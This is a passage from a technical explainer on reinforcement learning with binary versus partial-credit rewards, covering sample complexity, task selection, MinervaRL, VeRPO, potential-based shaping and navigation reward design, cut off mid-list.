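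If the starting model, or base model, gives the correct response with probability α, training can make that response reliable with a number of reward checks roughly proportional to 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing blindly among k options at each of N steps, α is k^−N, and the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

The number of checks needed to train a model on a set of tasks depends on the hardest ones it still has to learn. Suppose the base model's pass rate is 0.001 or lower on the hardest 10% of tasks. Getting the average error below 10% then takes on the order of 1,000 checks, times a factor that depends on how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. If the pass rate on those tasks is no better than chance, the number of checks becomes exponential. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no learner restricted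 to outcome rewards can do substantially better in the worst case.

More pretraining on worked examples is not an efficient way around this barrier. In one theoretical model, raising the base model's pass rate on the hardest tasks above chance can take about as many labelled examples as reducing the error directly. But for an answer of N tokens with k options each, checking after every token reduces the work required from about k^N to about N × k, ignoring factors that don't depend on length. For 20 binary choices, that is a reduction from about a million to 40.

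A simulation agreed with the theory. Tasks that the base model had almost no chance of solving stayed unsolved with outcome rewards, but performance on them improved with step rewards. A comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base model on the MATH-500 benchmark provides weaker evidence. The trained model had higher pass rates across most of the difficulty range, but both models had an estimated pass rate of zero on the hardest problems. A limited sample can't distinguish a pass rate of zero from a very low one, and comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

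The barrier is also a worst-case result, so it shows only that some sets of tasks are this hard, and real ones may be easier. Counting only one text as correct makes the problem harder than it usually is in practice. The task of summing primes, for example, has many acceptable solutions, and all of them count toward the pass rate.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with binary rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the difference is one of degree. In practice, the question is whether the base model could have found the solution in a realistic number of attempts.

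The best-known evidence for the second view comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that trained models had a higher pass@1 than their base models but a lower pass@k when k was large. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. To see how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls, suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard.

| Model | Pass rate on easy problems | Pass rate on hard problems | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
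|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.05 | 28% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 0.95 | 0.001 | 48% | 55% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it has almost stopped solving the hard problems. A fall in pass@k is good evidence that training has narrowed the range of problems a model can solve. Training doesn't have to narrow that range, though, since MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the base model's.

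Pass@k is less reliable as a measure of what the base model knows. As with the AIME questions, a model that makes thousands of attempts may reach a correct final answer by a lucky guess. Failure is also inconclusive, because a base model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a pass rate as high as about 0.3%.

Akgül and colleagues looked instead at individual tokens, using four pairs of base and trained models. Each base model answered the MATH-500 problems, always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers recorded the trained model's most likely token at every position. The two tokens differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. Where they differed, the trained model's token ranked about second on average in the base model's list. The paper's text states that this token was always in the base model's top five, but its results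 show it outside the top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while inserting random alternatives did not help. The design almost guarantees the exact match, because choosing the trained model's token at every disagreement produces the text that the trained model would have written. The informative finding is that this took so few replacements.

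A small number of changed tokens doesn't necessarily mean that the base model already had the ability. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a change at 2% of positions affects 20 tokens. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.3, it would generate all 20 with a probability of about 3 × 10^−11. No single token would be unusual, but the base model would almost never write the whole solution. Many other solutions may also be correct, so token counts alone can't show whether the base model had the ability.

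A second experiment by Akgül and colleagues supports their view more strongly. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples a few hundred attempts from the base model, keeps only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and trains on the tokens where the model was uncertain. It generates no new attempts during training. On six mathematics benchmarks, it matched or exceeded models trained with full reinforcement learning, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. For these models and benchmarks, the base model's own successes were enough to produce the full gain from reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't test longer training on harder problems.

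The evidence for new abilities is more limited. MaxRL's gains in pass@k suggest that training can widen the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. Akgül and colleagues also cite controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which found genuine gains from reinforcement learning, but only on problems that were difficult but not out of reach. Controlled experiments are in principle the better test, because researchers can choose what the base model learns beforehand and then test the trained model on something else.

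Training on tasks a model only sometimes solves could still help it solve much harder ones, if skills transfer from shorter tasks to longer ones. Suppose a policy gets each choice right with probability 0.7. It solves tasks with five choices about 17% of the time, so most groups of eight attempts contain a success. If training on these tasks raises its accuracy to 0.95 per choice, and the skill transfers fully, its pass rate on tasks with 20 choices rises from 0.08% to 36%, even if it never practised them. The worst-case bounds don't rule this out, because they allow for cases where nothing useful transfers between tasks.

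Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the length of the task. With 1,000 attempts, the original policy had a 55% chance of solving a given 20-choice task, so it could already have had the ability by a pass@k measure. On a 100-choice task, its pass rate was about 3 × 10^−16, too low for it to find a solution in any feasible number of attempts. After training on the short tasks, the policy would solve the 100-choice task about once in 170 attempts.

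## Ways to get a training signal from hard tasks

Developers can help a policy that rarely succeeds by training it on shorter tasks, sampling more attempts at each task, giving it worked solutions to learn from, or replacing the binary reward with a finer one. All of these methods have drawbacks, and some change which policy is best.

### Choosing the tasks

A curriculum moves from easier tasks to harder ones. If there are no easier tasks, a developer can make some from a known solution. In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a model most of a correct program and asked it to write the rest. When it succeeded often enough, they moved the starting point back, until the model had to write the whole program. In the earlier example with 20 choices and 70% accuracy on each, a policy that receives the first 15 choices succeeds 17% of the time instead of 0.08%.

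Dou and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 7,456 programming problems. The full method solved 36.1% of the test problems, compared with 34.6% without the curriculum. On competition problems, the hardest group, it solved 8.6%, compared with 7.1% without the curriculum. These gains are small, and the method needs a reference solution for every problem. For most of training, the model also continues programs that someone else began, which may discourage it from trying other approaches.

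*DAPO* (2025), an open system for training language models, instead discards groups that teach nothing. It keeps a group only if

0 < K < G,

where K is the number of correct attempts and G is the size of the group. It then samples more tasks until the batch is full, which it calls dynamic sampling. The number of useful groups per update therefore stays constant, and DAPO reached the same performance in fewer steps than training without the filter.

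The extra sampling can take a lot of computation. If every task had a pass rate of 0.01, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts would be kept, so filling a batch would take nearly seven times as many attempts. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports three to nine times as many samples per batch at the worst points. Some of these samples came from useful groups that didn't fit into the batch, which the developers saved for the next one. DAPO argues that training time need not rise in proportion, because a few very long attempts usually determine how long a batch takes.

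Filtering does little for the hardest tasks. A discarded group would have contributed nothing, so replacing it has roughly the same effect as using a larger batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering discards most hard tasks, so the policy learns from a narrow range of medium-difficulty tasks.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that, on hard tasks, filtering increases the average penalty for a wrong attempt far more than the average credit for a right one. With a pass rate of 0.01 and groups of 16, the penalty becomes about seven times as large. This is less serious than it sounds, because the average rises only because it no longer includes the wrong attempts in all-fail groups, which had an advantage of zero. In every remaining group, the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero.

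In one experiment, however, reported in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at about step 75, and after that the run with filtering did worse than the run without it. The paper suggests that filtering can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. That explanation doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together, so the cause remains unclear.

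Developers can avoid wasted attempts by predicting a task's difficulty before they sample. Binary rewards vary most at a pass rate of 0.5, so developers usually aim for tasks near that rate. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most sped up training, but final accuracy on MATH-500 was between 67.9% and 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for tasks chosen at random. On the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, the selective methods scored between 43.3% and 49.0%, and random choice scored 45.5%.

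The predictions also go out of date as the policy changes. The existing methods misjudged the failure rate by more than 0.25 on average (two attempts in eight), and their errors began to grow after about 40 steps. Zhou and colleagues therefore re-estimate difficulty throughout training. They favour tasks of medium difficulty but keep some easy and hard ones, so that the policy doesn't forget the easy tasks and keeps seeing the hard ones.

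### Making more attempts

As noted earlier, a task with a pass rate of 0.01 needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The number comes from requiring (1 − p)^k to be no more than 0.05, so

k ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with a small probability p, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 3,000 attempts at p = 0.001. At p = 0.01 it is 299, so a batch of 256 tasks needs 76,544 attempts, compared with 4,096 for groups of 16.

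The same formula gives the lowest pass rate at which a group of a given size has a 95% chance of containing a success. That rate is 31% for eight attempts, 22% for 12 and 4.6% for 64. Going from eight attempts to 12 therefore makes little difference for a task with a pass rate of 1%.

Reinforce-Ada gives harder tasks larger groups of attempts. This avoids making 299 attempts at a task that the policy solves half the time, but it can't reduce the number of attempts a hard task requires.

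### Working backwards from the answer

If sampling is unlikely to produce a success, the developer can help the model construct one. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) does this for cybersecurity tasks with known answers, such as deciding which of 944 standard weakness codes fits the description of a software flaw. Its method, MinervaRL, runs GRPO with eight attempts per task. When no attempt earns full marks, MinervaRL shows the correct answer to a slowly updated copy of the model and asks that copy to justify it briefly.

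A copy of the model gets a question along with its answer and writes four explanations. MinervaRL checks that each ends in the right answer, then filters out those that are poorly grounded or reveal that the model had seen the answer. Every ten steps, the model trains on up to 256 of the accepted explanations, paired with the original questions. Those questions don't include the answer, so the model has to learn to reach it unaided.

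Averaged over 12 benchmarks and four starting models, MinervaRL scored 4.3 percentage points higher than GRPO. The gain ranged from 0.4 points for one model to 6.4 for another. For all four models, MinervaRL left a smaller share of tasks on which every attempt earned zero. Alam and colleagues also tried GRPO with 12 attempts per task on one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. That reduced the share of unsolved tasks too, but by less, and it didn't improve the benchmark results.

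| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 56.0 |
| GRPO, 12 attempts | 53.9 |
| GRPO plus training on the bare answers | 57.8 |
| MinervaRL | 60.2 |

Training on the bare answers produced a little under half of the gain, so the explanations seem to matter. However, each row reports a single run, and the two GRPO runs differ by 2 points, which suggests how much results might vary by chance.

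MinervaRL's advantage over GRPO also broadened with more samples. It scored higher in 32 of 48 comparisons when Alam and colleagues sampled one answer per question, and in 39 when they took the best of eight. This is the opposite of the narrowing that often follows GRPO.

The method requires a known answer for every task, and it increased training time by 39.3% in a short test. The explanations may also be rationalisations, because a model told that the answer is 77 can write plausible working that would not have led it to 77.

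This kind of training isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The extra updates make particular explanations more likely, even if another line of reasoning would succeed more often. Alam and colleagues limit this effect by using one-twentieth of the normal learning rate for the extra updates.

### Credit for part of a program

Finer rewards suit programs because the verifier already runs several tests. Suppose the Fibonacci task has ten tests, fib(0) through fib(8), plus fib(90) with a time limit. The policy writes four programs.

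- One has a syntax error and passes no tests.
- One returns n, which is right for 0, 1 and 5, so it passes three.
- One uses a fast loop that is correct from fib(3) onwards but returns 2 for anything smaller. It passes seven, including fib(90).
- One is Lambert's slow function. It passes the nine small tests, but fib(90) would take about 9 × 10^18 calls.

The table shows their GRPO advantages under an all-or-nothing reward and under a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed.

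| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fractional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |
| Returns n | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.50 |
| Fast loop, wrong start | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Slow function | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.22 |

The all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal here. The fractional reward steers the policy away from syntax errors and from returning n, but it gives the highest score to the program that skips the hard case. The loop just needs the right starting values to be correct, while the slow function needs a different method.

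The problem remains when the policy finds a correct program. If a fifth program passes all ten tests, the all-or-nothing reward gives it an advantage of 2.00 and gives every other program −0.50. Under the fractional reward, the correct program gets an advantage of 1.12 and the slow function still gets 0.85.

A policy that always passes every test is the best one under both the binary and the fractional reward. When no such policy is attainable, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose a cautious approach always passes nine tests out of ten, while a riskier one passes all ten 40% of the time and otherwise passes none. The cautious approach earns a higher average fractional reward, 0.9 compared with 0.4, although it never solves the task.

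This simple kind of partial credit has been disappointing in experiments. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in four combinations of model and algorithm, with 16 attempts per problem. With GRPO, the fractional reward gave faster progress early in training, but the advantage faded.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, fractional | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
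| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, and using the fractional reward for the first third of training before switching to the binary one. Neither clearly beat the binary reward. The researchers argue that a higher score often didn't mean a program was closer to being correct, and that partly working programs pushed the policy in conflicting directions. A lack of variety in the scores can't explain the result, since 77.5% of the groups whose scores differed at all contained at least three distinct scores.

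*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the number of easy tests, meaning tests that more than 80% of the model's programs pass. Before training, over 90% of the tests were already easy for the paper's 8-billion-parameter model on 53% of problems. A program can therefore score above average by passing a few more easy tests, without any progress on the hard ones.

Even when easy tests have a lower weight, a program that passes only easy tests may outscore one that also passes hard tests. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy and 5 hard. With weights of 0.15 for an easy test and 0.67 for a hard one, the first program scores higher, by 13.5 to 10.9. Wang and colleagues therefore also divide each weight by the number of tests of similar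 difficulty, which gives the first program 0.13 and the second 0.41.

In one experiment, the model could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results. With a binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups gave no training signal. With VeRPO, the figure stayed below 25% for most of training. The results below are for problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

| Reward | Pass@1 on Codeforces problems |
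|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 29.41% |
| Weighted tests only | 37.62% |
| Binary verdict with VeRPO's other changes | 34.68% |
| Weighted tests plus binary verdict (VeRPO) | 40.44% |

Partial credit accounts for 5.76 points of VeRPO's 8.83-point gain over GRPO. The rest comes from VeRPO's other changes, which include a bonus for succeeding in fewer revisions and raise the score to 34.68% without partial credit. When the model had only one try at each problem, VeRPO's average gain over GRPO across the benchmarks was 1.26 points.

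The weights can also be misleading because they depend on which programs are in the group. With the four Fibonacci programs, the slow function would still score higher than the fast loop, 0.89 to 0.79. Only one program passes fib(90) and only one passes fib(2), so the formula rates the two tests as equally hard.

### Counting requirements in long tasks

The strongest result for partial credit comes from longer tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work at a computer's command line, for example by finding and repairing a defect in a large project. After each attempt, a program checks the task's requirements separately. The reward is

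r = P / 20,

where P is the number of checks passed. The divisor is the same for every task, so 10 checks out of 20 earn 0.5, while 2 out of 4 earn 0.1. Yang and colleagues wanted longer tasks to count for more, and they designed each check to represent a roughly similar amount of work.

Within one task, this reward ranks attempts in the same order as the fraction of checks passed. Across tasks, it gives more weight to tasks with more checks. Passing every check in a four-check task gets a reward of 0.2, which is less than the reward for passing half the checks in a 20-check task. This weighting can change which policy is best when doing better on one kind of task means doing worse on another.

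Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. The benchmark has 89 tasks and counts only complete solutions, so partial credit in training led the model to solve more tasks completely. An earlier run with a binary reward raised the score only from 43.8% to 47.2%. But that run also used different tasks, an earlier version of the model, and a critic (a second network that predicts rewards to provide the baseline) without prior training. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

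Task quality also mattered. Training with the same kind of reward on a larger, unfiltered collection reached 59.9%. For the final run, Yang and colleagues used a language model to screen out tasks with hidden requirements, leaked tests or checks too weak to establish success.

Basing the reward on how many checks pass can also encourage a model to keep working just to pass a few more. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. In the main run, it rose from 10.4 to 20.7 tool calls per attempt and then levelled off.

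### Credit and penalties for single steps

Checks made during an attempt can provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) keep the outcome reward but also penalize each step that breaks a rule and reward each step that meets a requirement. They argue that programs can often detect a bad move, such as deleting a database, more reliably than they can measure progress.

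A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on command-line tasks with five random seeds. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per attempt with the outcome reward alone to 0.66 with penalties added. The success rates were 12.2% and 9.7%, respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. With penalties, the model took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive.

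These penalties are meant to change which policy is best. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time with one violation per attempt, and another succeeds 80% of the time with none. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.2 per violation, the second policy has the higher average reward, 0.8 versus 0.7. The ranking of policies by success alone stays the same only if the most successful ones can also obey the rules.

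Penalties don't work on their own, because a policy can avoid them all by doing nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, task success fell to zero with every seed. The same incentive arises temporarily when every attempt in a group fails, because only the penalties then distinguish the attempts. Li and Shi therefore pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action and start with a few demonstrations of that action.

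In theorem proving, a model can also earn credit for progress. A proof checker counts the remaining goals, and each reduction earns a credit. With this credit, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 iterations, compared with 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. Both versions eventually reached 100% in the runs that stayed stable, so the credit sped up training but didn't raise the final success rate. In software repair, every attempt failed all the hidden tests early in training, so credit for passing some of them would have given no training signal.

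Li and Shi cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on potential-based shaping, a safe way to give credit for individual steps. The method gives each situation a score and rewards each step by the change in that score. If all attempts at a task have the same starting score and the same ending score, the changes add up to the same total each time, so the scores in between don't affect the ranking of policies.

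This safety has a drawback for methods such as GRPO. If training compares only total rewards, the extra credit cancels out, and a group in which every attempt fails still provides no training signal. The credit helps only if training applies it to individual steps. In the theorem-proving experiment, by contrast, a failed proof with one goal left earns a higher total than one with three left. This provides a signal even when every attempt fails, but it could also favour reliable partial progress over a riskier attempt at a complete proof.

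### Learning step rewards from past successes

A model can also learn which steps deserve credit. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish steps in a robot's successful attempts from steps in its failed ones. The reward for taking action a in situation s is

r(s, a) = outcome + λ × log(w⁺ / w⁻),

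where w⁺ and w⁻ are how often that step occurs in successes and in failures, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. A limit keeps the logarithm from becoming extreme. If a step occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is 1.10. If the figures are 5% and 20%, it is −1.39.

Tsao and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A step that once led to success can then do so again. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the reward may encourage a reckless step that led to success only through luck.

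The proof assumes exact counts of past steps, whereas the robot experiments used a neural classifier and real environments that weren't strictly deterministic. Even so, fine-tuning a pretrained robot model with the new reward was roughly twice as fast as with the outcome reward alone. On some tasks, the robot learned only with the new reward.

The classifier needs some successes to learn from, so it can't help a policy that has never succeeded. But it can keep learning from a rare success long after it happened, and can then give useful rewards in groups where every new attempt fails. The drawback is that the classifier is an additional network to train, and it makes errors.

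Language models meet the determinism condition when they only write text, because choosing a token always adds that token to the text. But attempts rarely use exactly the same wording, so the classifier would have to recognise when differently worded steps are equivalent.

### Partial credit or a binary verdict

Researchers disagree about how far to replace binary rewards with more detailed ones. Yang and colleagues favour detailed rewards because a batch of their attempts takes hundreds of hours of machine time, and a binary reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt. Li and colleagues found that more detailed scores didn't reliably produce better programs. Wang and colleagues use both kinds of reward in VeRPO, and report that removing the binary reward lowered its Codeforces score from 40.44% to 37.62%.

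Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the models solved their training tasks. Li and colleagues' main model solved 77% of its training problems at least once with the binary reward, so it had successes to learn from on most of them. Yang and colleagues introduced partial credit because complete successes were too rare on many of their tasks. Complete successes were also too rare on the FlowFree puzzles described earlier, where the success rate rose only with partial credit.

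The evidence supports partial credit when full successes are very rare, attempts differ in how far they get, and each check covers a necessary part of the task. It favors a binary reward when the policy already solves a fair share of the tasks and many of the tests are easy or redundant. The binary reward also did better in all four of Li and colleagues' comparisons when the model had 16 attempts.

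Verma recommends adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero, then making that credit depend on a correct final answer if the policy starts to exploit it. After the second change, a group with no correct answers again earns nothing, so the change is safe only once successes have become reasonably common. Li and colleagues' two-stage experiment also suggests that an early period of partial credit may bring no lasting benefit if the policy could have started learning from the binary reward alone.

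Li and Shi suggest a test that takes little compute. Before training, the developer samples a few groups from the starting model and measures how much the partial scores vary within each group. Partial credit can't help unless they vary. Even then, the developer still has to find out whether higher scores lead towards complete solutions. In the slow Fibonacci example, the scores would vary, but training on the slow function's score of 0.9 would make the wrong method more likely.

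## Navigation: success alone or credit for getting closer

Navigation is the hardest case for the claim that binary outcome rewards dominate. Its benchmarks score success, but developers often also reward agents during training for each bit of progress towards the goal. This partial credit is easy to compute because the simulator tracks the positions of the agent and the goal, and can calculate the distance between them after every step. Developers don't need to write tests or train a judge. Half-finished programs and proofs have no measure of progress that is as easy to compute.

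### The distance reward

In PointGoal navigation, an agent enters an unfamiliar building without a map and has to reach a point given by its coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained an agent with a depth camera and a sensor for its own position and heading. It succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the target. The reward for each step was

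r = (distance before the step) − (distance after it) − 0.01,

where distance means the length of the shortest walkable path. At the end, the agent also received 2.5 times its success weighted by path length, the efficiency score defined earlier.

Suppose the target is 10 metres away. An agent that walks straight there in 50 steps earns about 10 for progress, loses 0.5 for time and gains 2.5 for reaching the target, for a total of about 12. An agent that stops a metre short after 50 steps earns about 8.5. A binary reward would give the first agent 1 and the second 0.

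After 2.5 billion steps of training from scratch, the agent failed in about one test attempt in a thousand, and its efficiency was within 3% of that of a perfect planner with a map. Even with a reward at every step, it needed 100 million steps to reach 90% of its best performance.

Developers still use this kind of reward. In *Think before Go*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find the place shown in a photograph, using the same algorithm as Wijmans and colleagues. The agent earns reward for progress along the shortest path, loses 0.01 points per step, and gets 5 points for coming within a metre of the goal and 5 more for also facing the right way. They found that the agent was still prone to wandering back and forth, so they added a penalty for distance travelled and for backtracking.

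### Turning a failure into a success

A different approach keeps the success-or-failure reward and changes the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended. In a maze, for example, a route that ends in the wrong cell is a correct route to that cell. The method stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the place it reached as the goal, and trains on both.

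"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string. The reward is −1 at every step until the strings match. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits (8,192 possible states). With relabelling, it solved the puzzle with 50 bits (about 10^15 states). A simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects with relabelling, which worked better there with a success-or-failure reward than with a distance-based one.

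Relabelling is still used for agents that take a goal as input, and *GCHR* (2025) builds on it. But it needs an algorithm that can learn from attempts at another goal, whereas GRPO and similar algorithms learn from fresh attempts at the stated task. It also needs an easy way to name the goal the agent reached. This is trivial when goals are coordinates. But if the instruction was to walk past the sofa and stop at the stairs, a person or a program would have to write a new instruction for the route the agent took.

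### A loophole in rewarding progress

*HiRO-Nav* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that finds household objects, gives its agent credit for getting closer to the target. The agent receives 10 for success and loses 0.01 per step. When it moves closer, it also receives a reward equal to the reduction in straight-line distance, but there is no extra penalty for moving away. Zhao and colleagues chose this asymmetry to encourage exploration, since a robot often has to move away from an object to find the door.

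Taken literally, the rule means a robot can earn more by stepping back and forth than by reaching the target. The robot moves 20 centimetres at a time, so alternating between a step towards the target and a step back earns 0.2 every two steps. Over the 300 steps allowed in training, that adds up to 30, or 27 after the time penalty. A robot that walked straight to an object 10 metres away would earn less than 20.

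Zhao and colleagues don't report that their agent exploited this. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, its success rate fell after the sixth of ten training steps, and they noticed that it often moved backwards. They attribute this to caution about collisions, but they did not test whether the distance reward contributed. Training as a whole raised success from 59.5% to 81.0% on a set of 200 tasks.

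### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Potential-based shaping, introduced earlier, closes the loophole by charging the agent for moving away. In navigation, the score of a situation s, called its potential Φ(s), is usually minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The potential must be zero once the attempt has ended, whether in success or failure.

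When one adds up these bonuses over an attempt of T steps, discounting later ones, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) = −Φ(s_0).

The discounted total of the bonuses depends only on where the attempt began. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal is four steps away, so the starting potential is −4. Walking straight there earns bonuses of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which come to 4.0 after discounting. An agent that first steps back and then returns earns −0.5 and 1.4 before the same four bonuses, and its discounted total is also 4.0. Since every policy receives the same extra amount, the best policy under the original reward remains the best.

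Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that, under the 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, only potential-based bonuses can guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same without knowledge of how the environment works.

Wijmans and colleagues use a reward close to this form, but it leaves out γ and does not reset the potential when an attempt fails. With the reset, an agent that stopped 3 metres short would receive a final bonus of 3, as much as another agent would earn by covering those 3 metres. Without it, an agent that fails earns more the closer it ends to the goal.

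### When the straight line leads into a wall

The guarantee concerns the best policy, not how quickly an agent finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the difference on 9 by 9 grids, where a barrier with a single opening separates the start from the goal. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other. Entering the lava ends the attempt with a reward of zero. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells in front of it.

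The basic reward is zero for failure and between 0.1 and 1 for success, depending on speed. The researchers compared it with two versions that added exact potential-based shaping. One used straight-line distance, and the other used distance along the shortest open path. Each figure in the table is the success rate averaged over all of training, for ten runs.

| Barrier and view | Basic reward | With straight-line distance | With shortest-path distance |
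|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Rewarding the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal gave no detectable benefit on either task, and it clearly slowed learning on the wall task with the smaller view. This distance falls as the agent approaches the barrier, even far from the opening, and may rise as the agent walks along the barrier to get through. In the final tests on the lava task with the larger view, the agent ran out of time without crossing the barrier in 23% of attempts after straight-line training, compared with 6% after shortest-path training.

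Resetting the potential to zero also had a side effect around lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line version, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Dying still isn't the best policy, because it forfeits the reward for reaching the goal, but an inexperienced agent reacts to the immediate bonus. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of attempts with straight-line shaping ended in lava, compared with 23% under the basic reward.

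Shortest-path distance also failed in some cases. On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus the formula gives for standing still, but shifting the potential to remove it did not solve the problem, so the cause remains unknown.

They also tried rewarding progress without penalizing retreat, the form of distance credit that Zhao and colleagues describe. The agent did not learn to reach the goal in any of 20 runs. Walking back and forth could earn about 2.0 after discounting, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. Zhao and colleagues probably avoided this because their agent had already learned to navigate by imitation and then trained only briefly, so it had little reason or time to learn to walk back and forth.

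### Success alone after imitation

Hong and colleagues used no distance credit in their main training runs. They started from Qwen3-VL 4B, a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate demonstrated routes. This brought it to 57.9% success on R2R-CE, the set of navigation instructions described earlier. They then let the model navigate by itself and, when it strayed too far, trained it on an expert's route instead. This technique, called DAgger, raised success to 65.4%.

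They began reinforcement learning only after that, on newly generated routes, with success as the only reward. The success rate rose to 73.8%. On RxR-CE, a larger multilingual dataset with more complex routes, it rose from 63.4% to 75.1%.

In a smaller experiment, they used GRPO to compare this reward with success weighted by path efficiency.

| Training | Success, R2R-CE | Efficiency score, R2R-CE | Success, RxR-CE | Efficiency score, RxR-CE |
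|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.4% | 58.8 | 63.4% | 54.1 |
| Path-efficiency reward | 68.9% | 63.1 | 67.7% | 58.3 |
| Binary reward | 70.1% | 65.6 | 71.0% | 62.1 |

The binary reward did better even on the efficiency score, which the other reward optimises directly. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, four with an efficiency of 0.90 and four with 0.94. Their standard deviation is 0.02, so their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for four failures and four successes under a binary reward. The policy would learn as strongly from a slightly shorter route as from the difference between reaching the goal and failing to reach it. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the table reports one run for each reward.

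The comparison supports plain success over a bonus for efficiency, but it provides no evidence about credit for getting closer, because both rewards give every failure zero.

### Partial credit without imitation

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided training the vision-language model in *ZeroVLN* on navigation examples because such training can damage the model's other abilities. When they trained two existing navigation systems on such examples from the same starting model, both scored zero on a set of twelve general visual tests. The starting model averaged 59.5%, and ZeroVLN's version averaged 59.2% after reinforcement learning.

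In ZeroVLN, the model describes in words where it wants to go, and a second network, the action expert, turns the request into movement. The action expert did learn from example routes. Before reinforcement learning, the combined system succeeded on 17.0% of R2R-CE tasks and 18.7% of RxR-CE tasks. The reward for each round of interaction was a weighted sum of four terms:

- success, which pays 1 when the agent completes the task
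- arrival, which pays 1 when the agent first enters the goal area, even if it doesn't stop there
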